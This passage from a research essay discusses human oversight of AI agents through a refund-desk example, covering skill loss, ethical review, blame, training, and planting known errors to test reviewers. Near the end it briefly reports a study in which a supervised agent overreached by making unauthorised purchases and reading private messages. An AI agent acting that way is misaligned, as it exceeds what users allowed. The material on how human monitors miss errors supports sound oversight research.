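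The argument has three premises: overseeing a task requires skill, people need practice to keep a skill, and an agent that does the task removes the practice. If all three are true, people get worse at supervising an agent the longer they do it. They also have fewer chances to notice the decline, because they seldom have to step in when the agent is more capable.

Overseeing an agent requires skill when the operator has to judge a difficult claim or finish one that the agent has abandoned. Operators can still do simpler checks, such as whether the agent stayed within its spending limit, after losing a good deal of skill. Evidence from flying shows that the need for practice varies with the skill. Of these factors, a company has the most control over whether the agent removes practice. Operators keep practising if they open the evidence and decide each claim before looking at the agent's verdict,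 rather than reading the verdict and looking for a reason to object.

Mitchell and colleagues think the damage extends beyond the task to vigilance and critical thinking. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to produce smooth summaries that nobody examines.

Critics object that the effects are modest and temporary, since people will learn to use agents sensibly, as they did search engines. Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a person must authorise an agent's actions, and following a long plan as it unfolds is much more demanding than evaluating search results. Second, people already report difficulty staying attentive, and one study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, agents are changing faster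 than people can adapt to them.

The reply about the speed of change is the most convincing, because an operator's knowledge of one version's typical mistakes can be wrong for the next. Knowledge of refunds doesn't go out of date in that way, though. The comparison with search engines shows that supervising agents is harder, which is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly but doesn't rule out that they will adapt. Brain activity during a task is weak evidence of what people can still do afterwards.

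The critics also have evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, cites two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. The review treats it as an open question whether generative AI will have the same effect, because a language model can also do the reasoning that a calculator leaves to the pupil.

### Measured skill loss

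The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors whose clinics introduced an AI system that helps to find adenomas. In examinations without the system, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

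*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although one would expect them to if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same kind of system didn't improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would have come to depend on it. The fall is a reason for concern, but the evidence doesn't establish that AI caused it.

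It is also an imperfect guide to the refund desk, because the doctors still performed every examination themselves, with a machine pointing out suspicious spots. Operators who only approve an agent's decisions give up far more of the task, so their skills could fade faster.

Manual flying has been studied for longer. According to the same review, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' hand-flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which fitted a mathematical model of forgetting to data from several fields, also estimates that practised physical skills decline most slowly. If the same is true of office work, a former claims clerk will still remember which screen to open long after she has become slow to see which document decides the case,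 and she may feel more competent than she is.

Several experiments concern people who are still learning. *The enrichment paradox* cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had practised with GPT-4 for only four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower in exams without it. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no such drop. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, particularly if they had used the help passively. These people had never acquired a skill to lose, so the results apply more to new recruits to the refund desk than to the eight former clerks.

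How people use AI help seems to matter more than whether they have it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and later without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker players may have asked more often, which would produce the same result. But in the researchers' model, later skill was more closely linked to how much reasoning people had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of the thinking to an AI assistant when feedback prompted them to reflect on how they were using it.

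### Practice without the agent

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says that bringing back the practice AI displaced is, in principle, a straightforward remedy for skill loss. Mitchell and colleagues want staff to do the underlying task regularly without AI, or to alternate between assisted and unassisted work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends scheduling such practice like maintenance, as airlines do with manual flying. The evidence for these recommendations is mostly indirect. Studies of students and puzzle-solvers suggest that reasoning for oneself protects later performance, but they do not show how much practice an experienced supervisor needs, or how often.

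Casner's findings suggest that operators need to practise working out what happened, deciding which evidence counts and choosing what to do. Typing refunds into the system by hand would be less useful practice, because that skill fades slowly.

This could take very little extra time on the refund desk. Each operator already has to review 60 cases a day, and the software could hide the agent's verdict on six of them until she has entered her own decision. Across eight operators that makes 48 cases a day, of which the agent gets about one wrong. If the operators get 5% wrong, there will be roughly three disagreements a day, and a colleague can settle them in less than half an hour. Each operator would decide about 120 claims a month on her own and learn how she did on the disputed ones.

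Random cases are mostly easy, so they would not maintain an operator's ability to handle difficult ones. The company could add a few claims the agent has handed over and hide its summary as well, so that the operator has to reconstruct the case from the documents. Six a day is a guess, and the company should raise the number if an operator's unaided decisions get worse over several months.

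## Ethical oversight

An operator who stays skilled at deciding refunds can tell whether the agent has applied the shop's policy correctly, but some decisions follow the policy exactly and are still unacceptable.

Suppose a woman buys a suit for her husband, who dies two weeks later. She asks for a refund 41 days after the purchase, but the shop's limit is 30 days. The shop's AI agent reads the dates correctly, cites the right rule and sends the standard refusal, which ends with a wish that she enjoy the suit. An operator looking for errors would find nothing to flag in this reply.

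In error detection, the operator compares the agent's decision with the facts and the policy. In ethical oversight, she may also question the policy itself and how the agent treated the customer. She might think the shop should pay, or that the deadline should stand but no widow should get that email. If the agent had required the woman to upload a death certificate to get the refund, that demand could be cruel even if the refund was right.

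A better agent would only enforce a harsh rule more reliably, but the shop can change the rule. If its policy extends the deadline after a death in the household, refusing a bereaved customer under the old deadline becomes an ordinary error instead of an ethical problem. The agent can then avoid that error, and a trainer can plant it in a practice batch.

### Why one exception is not enough

Suppose three of the 1,000 daily claims come from bereaved customers who missed the deadline. The team reviews 480 random claims a day, so over a 30-day month it sees about 43 of these 90 claims. If the operators pay every bereaved customer whose claim they see, the shop treats people in the same position differently depending on luck. Having the agent hand over every claim that mentions a death would be fairer, but only someone who controls the agent's instructions can arrange that.

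Deciding how far to go is harder. Customers also miss deadlines because of illness, a house move or a lost job, and a shop that pays everyone with such a reason effectively has no deadline. Asking for proof is intrusive, but not asking rewards people who lie. Fixed rules treat everybody alike, while discretion lets staff respond to circumstances but also favour people they like. Experienced staff will disagree about where to draw the line, even with more training. The shop has to choose a line it can explain to a customer who falls just outside it.

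### A pattern that no single case shows

Suppose the agent tries to prevent fraud by refusing a claim when the name on the receipt differs from the name on the customer's account. Each refusal is defensible, but the rule mostly affects people who changed their name when they married and people whose names have several spellings in the local alphabet. Say a tenth of claims come from these customers, and the agent refuses 30% of their claims and 20% of everyone else's.

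An operator who reviews 60 claims a day sees about six from this group. On average the agent has refused 1.8 of them, but would have refused 1.2 if it treated them like other customers. She would not notice a difference of 0.6 cases a day, and each file she opens contains a genuine mismatch. Over a month's 30,000 claims, that adds up to 300 extra refusals, far more than chance would produce.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study of a similar problem in hiring. People chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and their names and memberships hinted at their race. When the researchers supplied racially biased suggestions presented as coming from an AI, people's choices tended to follow the bias. Because those four candidates were equally qualified, an observer of one person's three choices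 could not have called any of them discriminatory.

### The argument for a human reviewer

Some laws treat human review as a safeguard in itself. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The idea that a reviewer makes such decisions acceptable depends on four premises:

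1. The reviewer notices that a decision raises a moral issue.
2. She has a sound standard to judge it by.
3. She has the authority to stop it.
4. She uses that authority when she should.

Review protects the customer only if all four conditions hold in the same case. If each condition held independently in 80% of the cases that matter, review would stop about 41% of unacceptable decisions.

### Noticing the issue

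A reviewer can miss a moral issue because nothing on her screen points to it. If the agent summarises a widow's late claim as "day 41, limit 30, refuse", the reason for the delay appears only in the widow's letter. One reply is that companies can tell reviewers to look harder.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two such instructions on 93 people, mostly students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they picked five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". All participants learned how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they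 would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

In the first task, the people who had read about errors opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with about eight in the group with only basic instructions. But they chose no better. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants in each task, while the basic group picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The people who had read about errors were also more satisfied with their decisions, rating them 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the basic group. The people who had read about their responsibility felt more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better than the basic group.

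The basic group already got more than four out of five right, so there was little room for improvement, and a larger study might find a small benefit. Kupfer and colleagues had expected the reminder of responsibility to work because, in an earlier experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people who were responsible for their overall performance made better decisions. Reading a sentence about the law may be too weak to have the same effect as having to answer for the results.

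Reviewers sometimes notice a system's mistakes. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who corrected mistaken advice from an algorithm. It also reports an original experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. The child welfare experts presumably had information about the families that the algorithm lacked. An operator who reads the widow's letter has a similar advantage over one who reads the agent's summary. Neither operator can see the name-matching pattern, because it isn't in any file.

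### Judging by whose standard

Reviewers who notice an issue may judge it by their own prejudices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports the largest experiment on this, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done a task, and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done many sums correctly or had paid back more of a loan.

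Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from an AI that used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. That was still enough to change which gender they favoured. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the discriminatory AI they favoured men, and with the fair AI they favoured neither. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. The professionals' own preferences, such as Germans'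 preference for German applicants, influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

These people knew that the AI took gender and nationality into account, and they were free to overrule it, which suggests that the weakness lay in their standards or their willingness to apply them. But most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. The experiment paid for performance, not fairness, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance better, with an accuracy of about 91% compared with 85%. Refund desk operators who are scored on speed have a similar reason not to pause over a widow's letter.

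EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission unit, concludes from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The participants may have lacked guidance. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants asked for more guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Written guidance would help, but the company can write it only for cases it can foresee, and such guidance replaces some of the reviewer's judgement with another rule.

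### Authority and the moral crumple zone

A company can meet the third premise on paper by giving operators a button that reverses any decision. But this may do more to provide someone to blame than to protect customers. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

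One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed it mainly on human error.

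In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Some of the blame may be fair, since the plant operators did shut off the pumps and the safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, but objects to blaming the nearest human for what designers and managers also caused. Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians largely escaped blame. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced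 the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects the problem mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. At the refund desk, that could be a newspaper story about the widow, followed by a statement from the shop that a trained employee had reviewed her claim.

AI agents choose their own steps, which makes it easier to blame operators unfairly. Passi and Singh warn that people may remain formally accountable for outcomes while losing sight of how an agent reached them. Sterz and colleagues argue that a company can't fairly blame an operator if it withholds power and knowledge from her. But that argument only helps her if somebody investigates what she could see and do.

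### Using the authority

Reviewers may also have authority but not use it. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first.

Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. There is also a case for it, since an employee who overrules company policy whenever she disagrees with it imposes her own morality on customers who never agreed to it. A better policy would let her pause a decision for a day and require someone else to decide whether to change it. That doesn't take much courage, provided she faces no repercussions.

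### Whether review excuses a bad system

Critics of laws that rely on human oversight say that promising a human reviewer makes people comfortable with systems that nobody should use. They also say it moves responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to frontline staff who have little influence over it. Employers can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything, and laws that require "meaningful" review rarely define it. Giving reviewers more discretion does not guarantee fairer results. In parts of the United States, judges who use risk scores have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and some have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

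The critics would shift the burden of proof to public bodies. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, a public body would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits those decisions, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the explanation for public approval.

The criticism is strongest against using review to justify a flawed system, and it doesn't show that reviewers are useless. Somebody has to read the widow's letter, and a customer may reasonably want to put her case to a person who can understand it, whether or not that changes the decision. Much of the critics' evidence comes from courts, police and welfare agencies, where more is at stake than in a shop. But their demand for evidence applies to any employer. Similarly, the title of an article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight. A shop that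 can't show that its operators ever stop an unacceptable refusal shouldn't tell customers that they do.

### What ethics training achieves

Ethics courses have some effect, but researchers have mostly measured what people know, think or say afterwards. *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions* (Gulseren and Turner, 2019) examined six meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and found effects ranging from minimal (a shift in the average of less than 0.3 standard deviations) to moderate (up to 0.7). At 0.3, the average trainee would do better than about 62% of untrained people, compared with 50% if the course did nothing.

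One of those meta-analyses covered 150 studies of ethics courses in the sciences. About 40% of the studies aimed to improve moral reasoning and judgement, 30% awareness and knowledge, and 20% moral character, including how people saw themselves. An operator could improve on any of these and still approve the widow's refusal. Another, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017) by Medeiros and colleagues, covered 83 studies of business ethics courses. It found a large effect only on ethical decision-making, a moderate effect on ethical behaviour, and small effects on awareness and attitudes. It also found considerable problems with many of the evaluators' measures.

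The measures are weak in research ethics too. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 articles on courses for researchers and the tests used to evaluate them. Only 46 described a measure as validated, meaning checked to see whether it measures what it is supposed to. The review found 15 different measures that dealt with research practice and had supporting evidence, but the evidence was strong for only three. According to Gulseren and Turner, studies tend to report larger effects when the instructor evaluates the course, which is a reason to have someone else do it.

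A few studies of ethics teaching have measured conduct. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes two randomised trials by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which classes on animal ethics led students to eat less meat at the local restaurant. In *Effect of Ethics Seminar on Moral Sensitivity and Ethical Behavior*, nurses' scores for unethical behaviour fell from 12.59 to 9.47 after a seminar, although their moral sensitivity did not rise significantly. These nurses had started with a higher score than the comparison group (10.67), so part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

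These results show that teaching can change what people do, at least when the choice is theirs. A student can skip the burger without a manager's permission, but an employee who stops a refusal may have to contradict a manager. The evidence on workplaces is also more limited, as earlier reviews mostly dealt with academic ethics education, according to *Outcomes of Ethics Training Programs in the Workplace* (2026).

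The evidence on teaching methods is somewhat more useful. Gulseren and Turner report better results from courses of four to nine hours than from shorter or longer ones, and from courses with fewer lectures and more practice, cases and debate. *Effective strategies for research integrity training* (2021), another meta-analysis, found that training worked best when learners were emotionally involved in working out how to handle a problem, and that discussing ethical problems in a mainly intellectual way was significantly less effective. This is compatible with Gulseren and Turner's finding that written cases with little emotional content worked better, because a soberly written case can still emotionally involve a trainee who has to decide it and tell the customer the decision.

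### Training for the refund desk

The refund company could spend about six hours on ethical oversight, spread over several sessions. Nobody has tested the following programme as a whole.

The trainer starts with cases in which the agent applied the policy correctly, such as the widow's claim. Each operator decides the case alone, writes down her reasons, and predicts how her decision would affect the customer and others in the same position. Then the group discusses the case, ideally with a customer present. Some cases should be sad but not deserve an exception, or trainees will learn that the right answer is always to pay. The company should turn the conclusions into guidance and, where possible, into new instructions for the agent.

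Operators can't find the name-matching problem by discussing cases, so they also need practice in reading monthly totals. The shop doesn't record which customers got married or where they come from, but the account history shows which customers have used more than one name or spelling. The table shows invented figures for one month.

| Reason for refusal | Customers with several names or spellings (3,000 claims) | Other customers (27,000 claims) |
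|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | 300 (10%) | 2,700 (10%) |
| Name mismatch | 360 (12%) | 540 (2%) |
| Other | 240 (8%) | 2,160 (8%) |
| All refusals | 900 (30%) | 5,400 (20%) |

The totals show the gap, and the breakdown shows that the name rule causes all of it. If missed deadlines had caused the gap, the operators would have needed to find out why these customers claim late before calling the refusals unfair. The operators still have to judge whether the fraud the rule prevents is worth 300 extra refusals a month, and whether another check, such as the order number, would work as well.

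The company should check the operators' own exceptions in the same way. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing decisions to override an AI, since people may use overrides to favour those they prefer. Operators on the refund desk could easily make exceptions for customers who write moving letters in good English, and send the standard refusal to a customer who writes "husband dead, want money back".

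Operators should then practise stopping a decision while somebody pushes back. The trainer plays a manager who says that the policy must be followed and the queue is long. The operator keeps the decision on hold, says in two sentences who would be harmed and what she proposes, and asks who will decide and by when. In another exercise, the manager tells her to approve 200 cases before lunch without reading them, and she refuses. She also practises accepting a decision against her when she is given reasons, and taking the case to someone more senior when she isn't.

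This practice does little good if operators suffer for doing the same at work. The company should leave held cases out of their speed targets, and a named person outside the refund desk should answer each escalation within a day. The same person could hear objections from other staff, some of which will also be moral warnings. Passi and Singh recommend independent review of incidents and access to the relevant records. The review should start with what the operator could see, how long she had and whether she could have stopped the error, before anybody tells the public that a human approved the decision.

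## Testing whether the training works

A course can be judged by whether the trainees liked it, whether they learned what it taught, whether they work differently afterwards, or whether the organisation gets better results. These four levels of evaluation come from articles that Kirkpatrick published in 1959 and 1960. The refund operators could enjoy every training session and pass every test while their desk sends out as many wrong refusals as before. For the refund shop, a better result means that fewer harmful decisions reach customers.

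### From liking a course to fewer errors

Success at one level is a poor guide to success at the next. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) combined 34 studies that had measured at least two levels. How much trainees liked a course had a correlation of 0.02 with what they knew at the end of it and 0.07 with how they later did the job, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.11 with later job performance. The correlation was 0.18 for having trainees perform the task during the course, and also for asking them whether the training would be useful at work. Alliger and colleagues suggest that people who answer the question about usefulness consider whether their workplace will let them apply what they learned.

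Employers rarely measure the effects of training that matter most. In the mid-1990s, according to survey data in the same paper, they collected trainees' opinions on over 90% of courses, tested learning on about a third, checked behaviour at work on about a tenth and measured results on almost none.

Workplace training works on average. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, found an average effect on behaviour at work of 0.62 standard deviations, which puts the typical trainee ahead of about 73% of untrained people. But Grossman et al. (2011) point out that the effects in that analysis were substantially smaller for what trainees later did than for what they had learned. They also repeat a well-known claim that only 10% of training spending transfers to the job, though that figure is an estimate from 1982, not a measurement.

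Training against phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away passwords, is a closer comparison with oversight because staff have to notice a rare bad message that looks normal among many harmless ones. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-month randomised experiment at a large healthcare organisation in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They sent ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees to test annual awareness courses and training exercises built into the campaigns, and concluded that both offered limited value. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the reduction in successful phishing at 1.7%, and an employer that counted only completed courses would not have seen how small the effect was.

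A refund operator can also learn a skill and then not use it, for instance if a higher daily target leaves her no time to open every attachment. Or she may open them and flag more wrong refusals, but if the emails go out while her flags wait in a queue, the change in her behaviour doesn't help customers. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a summary of research for child welfare agencies, lists support from supervisors and colleagues, coaching and feedback among the things that help people use their training.

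### Planting errors in live work

Nobody knows how many errors an operator misses in her ordinary work, so the company has to add some that it knows about. Airports have done this for more than twenty years with threat image projection. While a security screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, a message shows whether the threat was a projected one, and another message appears if the screener misses a projected threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). After catching a projected threat, the screener checks the bag again without it.

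The method provides a score and makes threats less rare, which should help people notice them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the score reflects how well screeners catch real threats. They used results from about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real ones. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But the projected threats were easier to find. Screeners caught 79% of the real items and a higher share of the projected ones, approaching 90% in the later years, so a screener who scores 90% may not catch 90% of real threats.

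The refund company could copy this. Its software would take an old case that two experienced clerks had judged, replace the agent's verdict with a wrong one and put the case in an operator's queue. The customer received the real decision long ago, so nobody is harmed if the operator misses the error. The software should also insert some old cases with the correct verdict, to count how often operators flag correct decisions. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms properly at the airport, because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons such as an oversized bottle.

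### What 14 out of 20 means

Suppose an operator catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Her measured rate is 70%, but luck can greatly affect the result of such a small test. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests, runs from about 48% to 85%. A colleague who catches 17 of 20 may be no better than she is.

If she caught 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%. The company gets a similar range by pooling the results of all eight operators, with 20 errors each. It can therefore assess the team fairly quickly, but needs far longer to rank individuals.

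Buser and colleagues express the same problem as reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough indication. A standard formula for shorter tests gives a reliability of about 0.32 for 20 threats, a fifth as many (0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.7)). If refund operators differ as much as screeners do, about two thirds of the variation in their scores on 20 planted errors would be due to chance.

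Scores that have consequences for the person tested need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. At the airport, reaching 0.8 took 214 threats on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. An operator who saw two planted errors a day would need more than a working year to reach 481, and the agent would probably have changed several times by then.

The test also becomes less informative as people improve. Scores at the airport rose over the four years and bunched near the top, so the number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have started to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

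### Surveillance and gaming

Operators who know that any case may be a test are being watched all day. They may accept this if the company uses the results to decide who needs more practice, and resent it if a bad month costs them money. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. QIC-WD lists fear of sanctions from a supervisor among the things that lead people to use their training, which is an argument for this. But it is unfair to punish someone for a score that is mostly chance. A frightened operator may also raise her score by flagging everything doubtful, so the company should always report false flags next to the errors caught. It should tell staff that it plants errors and who sees the results.

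People can also learn to spot the test instead of the problem. Screeners have reported sometimes noticing a projected threat because it looked artificial. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 such images from an airport, along with many harmless ones. About one in six of the 600 had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The oddly angled threats were easier to find, but the researchers calculated that without them the share of threats missed would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag had a larger effect. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when they left out bags with little in them, where a threat is easy to see.

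The same could happen on the refund desk. Operators would soon notice planted cases with old dates or customers with no other purchases, so the software has to update such details. Errors that are too easy to catch could distort the score more than unrealistic details. For example, a refusal that quotes a rule the shop doesn't have is easier to catch than a misread date. The company should plant mistakes the agent has really made, including those that operators missed.

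The feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that a bag contains no fake threat may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Similarly, an operator who flags a case and reads "this was not a test" could drop a justified objection. The software should confirm planted errors immediately but send every other flag to a second operator without comment.

### How fast training fades

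People lose skills they don't use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), an analysis of 457 reports, estimates that without use people lose half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. The estimate covers skills with a physical component. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), an older analysis, found that physical skills last longer than mental ones, which matches the evidence from flying. Judgement about refunds might therefore fade faster than the 2025 estimate.

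The phishing evidence points to a similar period. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues tested 409 employees in total at an organisation that had just introduced an awareness programme. Employees were still significantly better at telling phishing from genuine emails after four months, but not after six. Reminders using videos or interactive examples then helped for at least another six months.

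Unlike these people, operators review cases every day, but so few of the cases contain errors that operators get little practice in catching them. A refresher every four or five months is a reasonable starting point. Planted errors would show whether that is often enough and would also give operators practice.

### A trial that would settle the question

Nobody seems to have tested training in overseeing AI agents the way Ho and colleagues tested phishing training, on ordinary staff at work over many months. A convincing trial would need an untrained comparison group, real agent errors and a late follow-up.

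Evaluators should choose at random who gets the training, because volunteers may be more careful to begin with and a manager may send the weakest operators. The other operators should spend the same number of hours learning something else, such as the refund software's menus, so that both groups get equal attention and time away from the desk. They can take the oversight course when the trial ends. Colleagues in the same room will share tips, so it is better to assign whole teams than individuals, although this requires more people.

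Both groups should then be tested on the same planted errors, in their normal queue and at their normal pace. The difficulty of the errors can greatly affect the results. HR Dive reports that in the phishing trial, 1.8% of employees clicked on a fake request to update a password, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy. A company that used password emails before a course and holiday emails after it would conclude that the course had made people worse. Some planted errors should be of kinds the course did not cover, because students in the Berlin experiments mainly got better at catching the kind of failure they had practised.

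The size of the trial depends on how small an improvement it needs to detect. Suppose untrained operators catch 50% of planted errors and trained ones catch 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about 385 planted errors, assuming every error is an independent test. The tests aren't quite independent, because some operators are better than others. If operators vary as much as the airport screeners did, and each is given 20 planted errors, the trial needs about 28 operators in each group. A desk with eight people can't do this alone, but a large call centre or several shops together could.

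The follow-up needs more people. If half of the gain is lost after six and a half months, the trial has to detect a difference of only five percentage points, which takes about 112 operators per group with 20 planted errors each. About 60 per group would be enough if each operator had 60 planted errors spread over several weeks. Testing at one, four and eight months would show whether the gain lasts and when operators need a refresher.

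The hardest outcome to measure is whether fewer harmful errors reach customers. The refund agent gets 2% of cases wrong, so if operators catch 60% of its errors instead of 50%, the share of wrong decisions left after their review falls from 1% to 0.8%. To detect that difference, experienced clerks would have to decide about 35,000 reviewed cases again from each group, which would take some 4,700 hours per group. Most trials therefore have to use planted errors instead of real ones. They also need a smaller check on finished cases, because operators may only have learned to recognise the planted errors.

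The researchers should publish in advance which result would count as success. The training works if, after eight months, trained operators still catch more errors than untrained ones without raising more false alarms. If that lead has disappeared by the fourth month, the course needs refreshers. If it holds only for the kinds of error they practised, the company has to keep adding new kinds to the training.

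### Changing the tool instead

Money spent on training can't be spent on changing the software or the procedure. After their trial, Ho and colleagues recommended technical measures, such as password managers that work only on the correct website. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic filter was more than six times as likely as a person to stop a dangerous command. No course in these studies improved people's performance by nearly enough to close a gap that large.

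Software can also help people judge AI output. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had already had AI training. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. A randomly assigned group also got a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting them. It showed the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers had derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the physicians without the nudge (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

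In the 2025 trial, flawed advice lowered AI-trained physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may recover around half of such a loss, although the two trials used different models and different physicians. The nudge is more than a reminder to be careful, because its traffic light gives physicians new information. But the light is also another automated system to rely on. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light turns green on a wrong diagnosis and gives the physician another reason to accept it.

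People's accuracy when working with an AI depends on the kind of support they get. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer questions about meals for diabetics, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people gave up 94 of the 203 correct answers they had reached alone. They then tried six kinds of support, each with 18 people. Showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy significantly, but having the AI ask reflective questions did not. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the questions.

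A badly placed cue can mislead even well-trained people. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested certified airport screeners with a system that draws a red frame around possible explosives. The researchers told the screeners that a frame could appear in the wrong place while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag, and let them practise on 66 images with feedback. The screeners still missed more knives when the frame was in the wrong place. The researchers suggest clearer instructions, or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection so that the screener doesn't have to judge the frame.

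### Permission rules that settled little

It seems sensible to let people set limits before an agent starts, when they are calm and have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

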